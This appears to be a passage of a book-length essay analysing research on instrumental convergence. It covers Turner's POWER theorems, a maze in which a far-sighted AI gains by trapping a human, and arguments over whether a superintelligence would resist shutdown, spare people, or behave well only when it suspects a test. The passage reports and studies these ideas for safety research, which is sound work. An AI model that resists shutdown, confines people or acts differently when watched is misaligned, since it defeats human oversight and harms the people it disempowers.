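One way for an agent to become more capable is to look further ahead. In Salib and Goldstein's bargaining model, patient agents were more likely to keep the peace because they cared more about the trade they would lose by attacking. But an agent with more foresight may also notice that someone could get in its way later, while there is still time to stop them. Researchers have studied this by simulating agents in small mazes and by proving theorems about what agents with randomly chosen goals would do.

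### Power on a grid

Both kinds of research use a measure called POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Put an agent in a state s, such as a cell on a grid, and give it a random goal in the form of a reward R for each state it might visit. Let V*(s, γ) be the total reward it collects by following the best plan for that goal. The discount factor γ sets its planning horizon, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. Then average over all the goals the agent might have:

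POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Thorstad, restating the definition, explains that subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current position, and that the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The difference in POWER between two positions is the average instrumental value, across goals, of being in one rather than the other.

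For example, suppose an agent is on a three-by-three grid. At each step it can stay put or move to a cell above, below or beside it, and the reward in each cell is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent looks only one step ahead, its POWER is the average of the best reward it can reach in that step. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). A corner offers three choices, an edge four and the centre five, so POWER is 0.75 in a corner, 0.80 at an edge and 0.83 in the centre.

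A very far-sighted agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there, so the few steps along the way hardly matter. Its POWER is close to 0.9 wherever it starts, and slightly higher in the centre. On this grid, foresight makes the agent's starting position less important because nothing can stop it from reaching any cell.

### A human who never adapts

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo extended POWER to a pair of agents that stand for a human and a powerful AI. First, for each of many random goals, the human learns the best plan for a world in which the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze those plans and let the AI learn the best plan for its own goal against each of them. They chose this order because a powerful AI would probably learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still from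 its point of view.

The AI's POWER is the average reward its plans earn against the frozen human, on the same scale as before. The human's POWER is what its old plans earn now that the AI has a goal of its own. Those plans may no longer be the best, but the human can't change them.

The two agents' goals are unrelated, so you can't predict one from the other. To find out whether their POWER is also unrelated, Harris and Suo built a maze with 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid and calculated both agents' POWER for all 961 pairs of positions. They then calculated the correlation, which is 1 if positions that are good for one agent are always good for the other to a matching degree, −1 if they are always bad for the other to a matching degree, and 0 if there is no such tendency.

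They did this for two planning horizons, giving both agents the same horizon each time. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward counts a tenth as much for each step it is delayed. With 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as one now.

At first, the agents could pass through each other. For the short-sighted pair, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.54, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI was at a dead end. In one cell, for example, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a nearby corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. The AI also had the most POWER at junctions, but the human's position hardly affected it.

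The correlation for the far-sighted pair was weaker, at about −0.32. Central positions now mattered more than local junctions, and the human's position still had little effect on the AI. Harris and Suo call the general pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents' interests conflicted even though their goals were unrelated.

### Losing out without a fight

These negative correlations can arise without rivalry. In the experiments, each reward depends on the positions of both the AI and the human, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards, even if the two never touch.

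Suppose the human can go left or right and looks only one step ahead. If the AI can't move, the human picks the better of two rewards, which averages 0.67. If the AI can choose between two cells, each direction could bring the human either of two rewards, depending on what the AI does. The human's best plan is then to pick the direction with the better average, and its reward falls to 0.62 on average. The AI's own POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.67 because it has gained an option.

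The human would lose just as much if the AI chose by tossing a coin, because their goals are unrelated. The human does worse because the AI has become harder to plan around, although the AI gains nothing from the human's loss.

This could account for most of the conflict between the short-sighted agents. In a made-up maze with 5 dead ends, 20 corridor cells and 6 junctions, the same effect produces a correlation of about −0.5 when the agents look only one step ahead. The effect also explains why the human's position made no difference to the AI, because the AI knows the human's plan and can always pick the best of its own options. The first results are therefore weak evidence that an AI would have a reason to act against people, but better evidence that an AI pursuing its own ends could make life harder for people who can't adjust to it.

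### The dead-end corridor

Harris and Suo then added a rule that the two agents couldn't be in the same cell. This left 930 pairs of positions, and each agent could now block the other's path.

| | Short-sighted (0.1) | Far-sighted (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can pass through each other | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The rule weakened the conflict between the short-sighted agents by giving them a shared interest in keeping apart. When they stood side by side, each blocked one of the other's moves, so both lost POWER. The human's POWER with the AI in the nearby corridor fell from 0.680 to 0.640, and the human now did slightly better with the AI at the junction. The AI's POWER now also depended on where the human stood.

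The same rule made the conflict worse when the agents were far-sighted. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI had the most POWER when the human was inside the corridor and the AI was close enough to shut the human in. In one case, the AI was two steps from blocking the exit. The human had much less POWER in the cells where the AI could trap it.

The correlations alone don't show this change, because with the rule in place they were the same at both horizons. The short-sighted AI did best by staying out of the human's way, while the far-sighted AI could gain by confining the human. A longer horizon went with weaker conflict when there was no physical contact, but with contact it gave the AI a use for its ability to block the human's path.

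The AI probably gains from trapping the human because its rewards depend on both agents' positions. If it can hold the human in one of a few cells, it has more control over which pair of positions they end up in. An AI whose rewards depended only on its own position would have less reason to trap anyone, but it might still do so under the new rule if the human would otherwise keep standing in the cell it wanted.

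Harris and Suo noticed that signs of this blocking appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9, though they describe the observation as anecdotal and did not publish the data. A sudden change is easy to explain for a single goal. Suppose the AI gives up 1 unit of reward now to get into position and gains an extra 0.1 at every later step. The extra reward is worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) in total, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.91, so the AI would set the trap only above that level.

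Averaging over many goals ought to make the change gradual, because different goals would make the trap worthwhile at different horizons. Harris and Suo were also surprised that the change was so abrupt. If the same thing happens in other settings, it would be another way, besides the treacherous turn, for an AI's behaviour to change suddenly while its abilities improve gradually.

### What the maze leaves out

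How far ahead an agent plans is only one part of its capability, and the experiments held the other parts fixed. Even the short-sighted AI found the best possible plan for its goal and knew exactly what the human would do. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how a weak agent changes as it becomes strong. Harris and Suo also lengthened both agents' horizons together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the AI's foresight.

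The human in the maze can't learn, retaliate, bargain or work for the AI, so the model mainly covers only one of the four roles that people can play for an agent, that of an obstacle. It could show that people become worth confining, but not that they become worth hiring. An AI might leave the corridor open if it expected people to fight back or wanted them to fetch something.

A correlation also measures how consistently two agents' interests conflict, but not how much either stands to lose. On the small grid, a far-sighted agent had nearly the same POWER in every cell, so a strong negative correlation between two such agents could reflect differences in POWER too small to be worth competing over.

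Harris and Suo regard their results as examples of what can happen rather than a systematic study. They point out that their rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real-world rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest. They also found that the conflict eased as the agents' goals became more alike and disappeared when the goals were identical.

### More options to lose

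A more general answer requires giving up the detail of the maze. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner leaves out the second agent and asks how many goals would favour keeping options open.

In his example, an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It cares only about which of the three it ends up with. For any goal that ranks candy highest, swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate gives a goal that favours waiting, and swapping the rewards for candy and the hug gives another. So for every version of the goal that favours candy, at least two favour waiting, which means at least two-thirds of the versions favour waiting or are indifferent.

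The same reasoning works for larger sets of options. If staying switched on gives an agent n separate copies of the options it would have when switched off, staying on is at least as good as being switched off under at least n/(n + 1) of the versions of any goal. If being switched off leaves two possible end states and staying on leaves 51, the larger set contains 25 copies of the smaller one, so the share is at least 25 in 26. Turner argues that the real world offers trillions of things to do while you are alive and very few once you are dead, so survival would be better under nearly every version of a goal.

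This result is for agents that don't mind what happens along the way, which makes them as far-sighted as possible. A small model shows what happens at shorter horizons. Suppose that switching off puts an agent in one fixed state forever. Staying on gives it one step of waiting, followed by a permanent choice among n other states. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that a random goal favours staying on is

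(1 − γ)/2 + γ × n/(n + 1).

The first term is the average reward for the step spent waiting, and the second is the average reward for the best state available afterwards, each multiplied by its weight. Their sum is also the chance of beating the switched-off state, because that state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Choices after waiting | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
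|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 55.0% | 94.9% | 99.4% |

Foresight and options increase each other's effect. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 hardly cares about later choices, so even a million of them couldn't raise the chance that it prefers staying on to more than 55%. A far-sighted agent has much more reason to stay on if it has many options. It would also have more reason to resist anyone who might switch it off, if it could do so without giving up too much.

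### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023, Turner added a note at the top of the post. He still thought the result was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and warned that the post could harm readers' intuitions.

His main objection was that the theorem assumes an AI's reward function is its goal and that the AI finds the best possible plan for achieving it. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust an AI system during training. If a system gets a reward for a correct answer, training makes it more likely to give similar answers. This doesn't mean the system wants rewards, or wants anything at all in the sense the theorem requires. So we can't find out how many of the AI systems people might actually train would resist being switched off by counting reward functions.

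Turner had acknowledged some of these limits in the original post, writing that the results assumed optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent could fully observe, and ignored how people would express rewards in practice. The later note treats these limits as decisive and points to his follow-up work, which doesn't assume optimal behaviour and handles rewards more realistically.

The objection applies to the maze experiments too, because Harris and Suo's AI also finds the best plan for a reward function drawn at random. We can't infer from either piece of work how likely training is to produce an AI that plans far ahead for a goal of its own. But if training did produce one, the reasoning about options would still apply, and the AI would usually have more ways to achieve its goal if it stayed on. Turner's note is a good reason to distrust the percentages as forecasts, but it doesn't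 show that a far-sighted planner would be safe.

### Power within reach

The theorem also applies only when one set of options contains copies of another. Real choices seldom meet this condition, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows how this limits what you can predict without knowing an agent's goals.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. Which position gives the agent more power?

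An agent that is happy with every outcome except one would choose the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding the outcome it dislikes. In the second, it would face a risk of about 8% of getting that outcome. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes would choose the second position, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%. You can't tell which position an agent will seek unless you know which kind of agent it is. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of every kind of agent.

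The difficulty disappears if one of the positions offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would choose it, because the first could rule out the outcome it dislikes and the second could guarantee the one it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so he expects the convergence thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining that much power.

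Absolute power gives T its highest possible value in the inequality for deciding whether to attack, whatever the agent's goals are. But Tarsney notes that absolute power might not tempt an agent with very good prospects, or one that would have to give up a lot to get it.

More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a matter of rivalry when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can be sure of getting what they want only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others. The dead-end corridor is one small example, since the AI's POWER was highest where it could take away the human's freedom to leave.

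### Would an AI have more choices without us?

Even if agents tend to keep their options open, they may not do it by getting rid of people. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that if Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, no matter how much money or power one would bring her.

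This doesn't contradict Turner's result. Turner's agent tends to wait because it can then pick whichever it likes better, chocolate or a hug. Sia has nothing left to decide once she has acted, so if her desires are random, she is as likely to prefer the results of one action as those of the other.

Over a series of choices, Sia does favour keeping her options open. Suppose she sees a different prize on each of ten days, can take only one, and settles on a plan at the start. Nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. Each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, so she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

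But Gallow doubts that this would lead her to eliminate humanity. Other people force us to make decisions all the time, so a world without them might give Sia fewer choices. Trying to wipe people out might also leave a lot to chance, because success would depend on how they responded, and Sia tends to favour actions with predictable results.

Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on counting decisions rather than measuring how good the results are. Someone with a demanding boss makes plenty of decisions, but might get more of what they want without the boss. POWER measures how good the results are, and in the maze the AI gained it by reducing the number of places the human could go.

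In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. A bias towards having more choices leads her to play, so Gallow concludes that it isn't a bias towards staying alive. The logic is right, but in his example the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. Outside such games, staying alive usually gives an agent more choices.

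He also warns that an agent can be more likely to do something and still be unlikely to do it. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they still probably won't pick 500 million. Similarly, a slight bias towards exterminating humanity wouldn't make extermination likely.

That is less comforting if Sia has only a few options. Gallow proves that, in a choice among n actions, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular action, provided that she can care about the actions themselves as well as their results. If she had three options and one of them would kill everyone, she would have at least a one in four chance of choosing it. The bound becomes tiny when there are many options, but Tarsney observes that the precise odds in a sense don't matter, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more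 than enough to worry about. All these odds assume that Sia's desires are picked at random, which no developer would try to do.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad argues more directly against counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes an example in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room has several states the agent can move between, whereas shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Most versions of any goal therefore favour one of the rooms over shutdown.

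Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent does something like counting sheep. An agent that enters can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would prefer it to either room. For example, if there are 10 states to choose from outside Dreamland and 990 inside, a very far-sighted agent with random goals would have a 99% chance of choosing Dreamland.

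If the prediction is right, developers could make AI systems safe by giving them a pleasant place to retire to. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see 990 ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of states can't be used to predict what the agent will do, so it was no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown either.

This is a strong objection to treating the number of options as a forecast. A commenter on Turner's post had pointed out a similar problem, that the ratios change if you describe one branch in more detail than another. Turner agreed and said he had only the start of a theory about which descriptions were equivalent. The objection is weaker if the options differ in ways that matter for many goals. For example, an AI can't cure a disease, build a telescope or make paperclips in Dreamland, however many sheep are there.

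Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. The theorems concern keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents with discount factors close to 1 would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. The corridor shows that something like this can happen in one maze, but it doesn't show that an agent would go as far as causing a catastrophe, which Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs. An agent could also use the same sort of power to help people or save whales, if it wanted to.

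His last objection concerns the shuffled goals. He imagines he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling the values would make him a criminal of some kind. But he says he isn't lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing and his ability to learn made him far more likely to have decent values than shuffled ones. He thinks a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training data could also learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

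Thorstad is right that we can infer little about how likely an AI is to have a bad goal from the number of bad goals. But his comparison with his own upbringing works only if training would shape an AI's values about as reliably as childhood shaped his, and we can't determine that from the theorems. People could become obstacles even if the AI's values weren't as bad as a robber's. The AI would only have to want something in the distant future that people might prevent, and care too little about them to let them prevent it.

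## Could people stay useful for knowledge, upkeep or insurance?

An AI that outdid people at every job might still keep them because it wanted to study them, relied on them to keep its computers running, or thought they might prove useful later. But reasons like these can protect very different things. A biologist may leave gorillas in the forest, keep mice in cages, or keep only an animal's genome. An AI might likewise want people to be free, want them merely alive, or want only stored information about them.

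### An interesting species

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its AI should be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes and disputes this argument in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

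Part of the appeal of Musk's plan for a curious AI is that nobody has to decide whose morality to give it. The plan also doesn't require people to be good at anything. A curious AI values knowledge for its own sake, so people have instrumental value to it as something to learn about. Musk is surely right that there is more to learn from a city than from a crater.

Alexander replied that many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It would also run out of things to learn. Alexander pointed out that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

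The online essay *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* offers a similar hope, that an AI whose goal is to learn and grow would protect people as a source of information and new ideas. A commenter replied with the saying that all happy families are alike, but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Such an AI might learn what it could from happy people while it still needed them, then turn to misery because it is much more varied.

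Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the AI that Musk wants. A company might reward an AI whenever it seemed curious and end up with one that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. During training, that AI would explore lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune. Later, it might empty the solar system to be sure of knowing everything about it. An AI that measured interest by complexity might replace people with random noise. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that the right kind of curiosity is about as hard to achieve as good values.

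In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to Musk's argument. They say in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a superintelligence probably wouldn't value fascination. An AI could test hypotheses without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without feeling dedicated. If it did value fascination, it could find more fascinating uses for our matter and energy, such as building other minds to study. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truth.

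Some people expect human advice to stay valuable because a range of perspectives always helps. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that a superintelligence could design minds that were far more varied than ours and used less energy. Their claim is more plausible for an AI with mature technology than for one that has only just overtaken us. For a while, people would be the only complicated minds available that AI systems hadn't built, and their advice might expose mistakes the systems shared.

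### What an answer is worth

An AI that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake could still use it to make better decisions. Information is worth only as much as it improves the agent's decisions, so it is worth less to an agent that can already decide well without it.

Suppose an AI wants a town's land and can offer the residents either money or new houses elsewhere. They will accept only the offer they prefer, which is worth 100 to the AI, and the other is worth nothing. The AI can guess which they prefer, or ask them and get a reliable answer.

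| How often the AI guesses correctly | Expected result of guessing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The residents know what they want equally well in every row, but their answer is worth less to the AI as its model of them improves. If asking takes time and effort worth 2, the AI should stop asking once its guesses are right more than 98% of the time.

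Higher stakes make asking people more valuable. If the right offer were worth 10,000, an AI that guessed correctly 99% of the time would still gain 100 on average by asking. People therefore lose value as informants only if the AI's error rate falls faster than its stakes grow.

But the AI needs to know what the residents want only because they can refuse. If it could take the land anyway, even a perfect answer would be useless to it. Much of what people could tell a powerful AI is likewise useful mainly for dealing with people.

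Some knowledge about us might stay useful for longer. We are the only technological species an AI could examine, so we might help it predict others it met in space. It would have to decide whether it needed living people for this or could learn as much from records.

### Scans, specimens and civilisations

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and use the scans to run simulations. Most of the simulated people would be crude, like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more to them than preferences about traffic. After learning the general principles of intelligent life, the superintelligence would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

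Nobody can scan or simulate a person in this way today, but an AI could learn a lot from a small number of people without that technology. Suppose it wants to know what share of humanity would react in a certain way to some event. A random sample of 1,000 people gives an estimate with a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a sample of a million reduces the error to about 0.05 points. Testing everyone would remove the remaining error, but would take 8,000 times as many people as the million-person sample.

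A sample of individuals does not show what people do together. Nobody could predict the next century's music or politics by examining a million people one at a time. This is the best argument for keeping a whole civilisation, since it will go on producing things that no record of its past contains. A good enough simulation would weaken the argument, because an AI could run it thousands of times under different conditions, whereas a real civilisation runs slowly and only once. Until such a simulation was possible, the AI would have no substitute for the civilisation itself.

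An AI might also value people as part of its own history. Yudkowsky and Soares think this very unlikely, and point out that such an AI wouldn't have to keep anyone alive, since it could preserve our brains or store a file describing how our atoms were arranged.

The desire for knowledge therefore gives an AI a lasting reason to keep information about people, because records take up few resources. It also gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive as long as records and simulations leave something out. It protects people's freedom only while the AI wants to see how they behave when left alone.

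### Cheap machines that mend themselves

Computers wear out, and people currently repair them, power them and build their replacements. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* asks why a superintelligence would get rid of people who already build data centres and mine rare metals for it.

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) develops this into an objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems. Their agent knows everything about its universe, exists apart from the resources it spends and never has to replace anything that decays. A real AI would depend on power stations, cooling pumps and chip factories, and might not know exactly where its supply chain ended. Whenever it seized something, it would risk destroying something it needed. Neyer concludes that a cautious AI would support the people around it, whatever its goals.

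In the discussion below the essay, Neyer added that people take very few resources to produce and maintain. He said they grow from dirt, water and sunlight, run on about 90 watts, heal themselves and make their own replacements. The same person can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. Neyer calls himself an amateur in AI safety, but he had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, where he learned how hard it is to make a robot reseat optical cables reliably.

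The commenter Donald Hobson replied that people are less efficient than they look, because plants capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels. By these figures, the land that feeds one 90-watt person could instead supply a robot with 900 watts. If the person works eight hours a day, the robot could use 2,700 watts during those hours from the same land. Using people saves resources mostly because they already exist, which matters much more to a new AI than to one that can build what it likes. Hobson also noted that people take years to train, need shielding from radiation, and cause trouble if an employer treats them badly.

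The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Neyer had given a good reason for an AI not to kill everyone suddenly, but no reason for it not to gradually automate everything people do. Neyer largely accepted this. He suggested watching for the first sealed data centre that could repair everything inside it, which he thought was still a long way off.

Ngo also pointed out that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people rather than treated them gently. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* unintentionally gives another example by describing people and AI as living in symbiosis, like farmers and the cows, pigs and chickens they feed and protect. Farming has kept these animals numerous, but one commenter observed that egg producers kill male chicks at birth because they will never lay eggs. The commenter feared that an AI would similarly breed people to be clever enough to repair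 it but not to fight it.

### How many people would it take?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed self-sufficiency as a test for when AI would no longer need human upkeep. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and repair everything involved. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

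She debated this forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra said that manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though these weren't yet very useful. She suspects that their main weakness is the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. She cites a 2025 advance by Google DeepMind, whose videos showed general-purpose robots coping with slight disturbances around them. Lee focuses more on the limits of the robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. A person can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery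 and need repairs after a few days.

The two problems require different kinds of progress. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 100 million after 13 years. If output tripled instead, this would take nine years. But if each robot lasted a week, making 100 million a year would keep only about two million working at a time. So we can't predict from production figures alone when robots could replace people.

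Lee expects a slow transition, partly because of his experience with delivery robots. After visiting a fleet made by the company Starship, he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He expects the same pattern in factories, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and people doing the rest, and thinks someone would still have to be on hand at each mine and telephone pole. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of us might need decades to restart its factories, even with the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover it by trial and error.

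Starship is good evidence that useful robots can spread slowly, but weaker evidence about AI systems that can redesign robots. Cotra also thinks AI might bypass humanoids by inventing tiny self-copying machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

Even if Lee is right about the date, the need for upkeep may protect only some people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers, perhaps one person in a hundred or fewer. Those workers also depend on farmers, doctors and teachers, so the full number must be larger. But the number could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra worries about what happens once a few thousand people would be enough, because an AI might then find enough volunteers or coerce the people it needed.

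An AI might also be able to do without people before it was self-sufficient, because it would only have to last until it could build whatever it lacked. If a tenth of its working chips failed every year, half would still work after six and a half years, and stocks of fuel would last longer with nobody else using electricity. Giving up human help so early would be a gamble, but an AI that expected people to replace it soon might take it.

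An AI's need for people to do upkeep does little to protect their freedom. Lee can imagine an AI directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do all their work, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They could refuse as long as the AI needed enough of them, which gives the AI a real but temporary reason to treat them well.

### Keeping what it could not rebuild

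An AI that no longer needed people could still be unsure whether it would need them again. Preserving them could then have option value, which is what an agent gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. Option value matters most when one of the choices is irreversible, as causing extinction normally is.

Suppose taking the Earth's resources is worth 100 to an AI. The AI also thinks it has a 5% chance of discovering, within a century, a use worth 300 for living people on a living planet.

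| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the Earth now | 100 |
| Leave it alone forever | 15 |
| Leave it alone for a century, then decide | 110, minus losses from the delay |

The AI should wait if it would lose less than 10 by doing so. People would then have a safe century, followed by a 95% chance of losing the Earth. They get that century only because the AI can reverse its decision later, since leaving them alone forever would be far worse for it than taking everything immediately.

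Keeping people as insurance matters less if the AI can make people again. It could store scans of everyone, take the Earth now, and clear some land for new people if it ever found a use for them. A more capable agent can undo more of what it does, so it has less reason to hesitate. It may also be better at predicting what it will need.

Records of people could also be useful to an AI as something to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what they call the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after superintelligence, though they don't consider its ending happy. In the story, an AI keeps records of people and sends out probes, which eventually meet aliens protected by a superintelligence of their own. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital people for their own purposes.

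In *Living with AGI*, an online discussion, one participant imagines people surviving only as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". Such insurance could work because people and computers are vulnerable to different things. A severe solar storm might wreck electronics worldwide without directly hurting anyone. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that disabled every machine but spared people, and a 1 in 10 chance that the survivors would rebuild the same AI, keeping people would save one ten-thousandth of the AI's prospects on average. To a space-faring AI, that would be worth far more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's total.

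But the AI could probably find better insurance. A spare factory in a shielded cave could reliably restart it, whereas people might prefer to leave it switched off or build a different AI. The AI's risk of losing everything would also fall once it had machines on many planets. If it still wanted people as a backup, a few thousand in a shelter might be enough.

### Someone may be watching

An AI also has reason for caution because stronger agents may exist elsewhere in space, and they might judge it by how it treated weaker creatures. An AI that had spared its makers would look like a safer neighbour than one that had not.

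Say that taking the Earth would improve the AI's prospects by a fraction g, that punishment would cost it a fraction L of its prospects, and that q is the chance of being punished for taking the Earth. If sparing the Earth is worth 1, taking it is worth (1 + g)(1 − qL). Sparing it is therefore better if

q > g / ((1 + g)L).

The table shows how high the chance of punishment has to be.

| Taking the Earth improves the AI's prospects by | If punishment costs it everything | If punishment costs it 1% |
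|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | no chance is high enough |
| 1% | about 1% | 99% |
| one part in 2.2 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 22 million |

An AI that could never leave the Earth would need to think punishment quite likely before sparing people to avoid it, while an AI with the whole Sun at its disposal should spare them even if it thought punishment extremely unlikely. Unlike most reasons to spare people, the possibility of an observer who would punish the AI can become a stronger reason as the AI gains access to more of the universe.

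The AI might take the Earth early, though, while it still had nothing else, and how much it would gain depends on how far ahead it looks. In *Transcript*, a record of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that an AI could colonise the universe slightly earlier if it used up the energy on the Earth's surface as it left. A slightly earlier start may add very little for an agent that plans over billions of years, while an impatient agent may care about almost nothing beyond the Earth. Foresight therefore reduces what the AI gains from taking the Earth, whereas in the maze it gave the AI a reason to trap the human.

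The weak point is q, because observers might want something else. They might punish an AI for wasting sunlight on people, or prefer a neighbour with no loyalties. Only the difference between the two risks matters. If the AI saw a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of punishment for taking the Earth and a 9 in 10,000,000 chance of equal punishment for sparing it, the difference would be 1 in 10,000,000. In the bottom row of the table, that would still be more than enough to justify sparing the Earth if punishment meant losing everything. But a tiny change in either guess could reverse the answer, and an agent may reasonably distrust a decision that rests on such guesses.

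Observers might favour mercy, because they may have stronger neighbours themselves and so have an interest in a custom of sparing the weak. But if they are as indifferent as the AI, they may take whatever they can from it, however it has behaved. In that case, the threat they pose gives the AI no reason to spare anyone.

The observers might also be the makers of a simulation. An AI offered an easy chance to seize the world may suspect that the world is simulated and that its developers are testing it. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that an imaginary simulator could restrain an AI more effectively than a steel door. If the AI wants real resources, it gains nothing by seizing simulated ones, but it may gain a great deal by passing the test.

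A more capable AI may be better at recognising ordinary tests, and it may worry less about aliens after exploring many star systems without meeting any. Ruling out a simulation built by someone far more capable than itself would be much harder. But how it treated people would still depend on what it thought the observers wanted to see. If they cared only about whether humanity survived, the AI could satisfy them by keeping people in captivity and caring for them well. People would keep their freedom only if the AI expected the observers to object to captivity.

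## Do people still add to what machines achieve?

In some fields, we can measure how much people add to a machine's work by comparing its results with and without their help. Chess has the longest record of such comparisons.

### Chess partners

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves. In the first match he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month before. Kasparov had lost his advantage in calculation because both players could now use a computer that calculated better than either of them.

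Freestyle chess went further and allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament in 2005 with ordinary computers. Their rivals included Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, and grandmasters using computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could do better than a strong machine alone.

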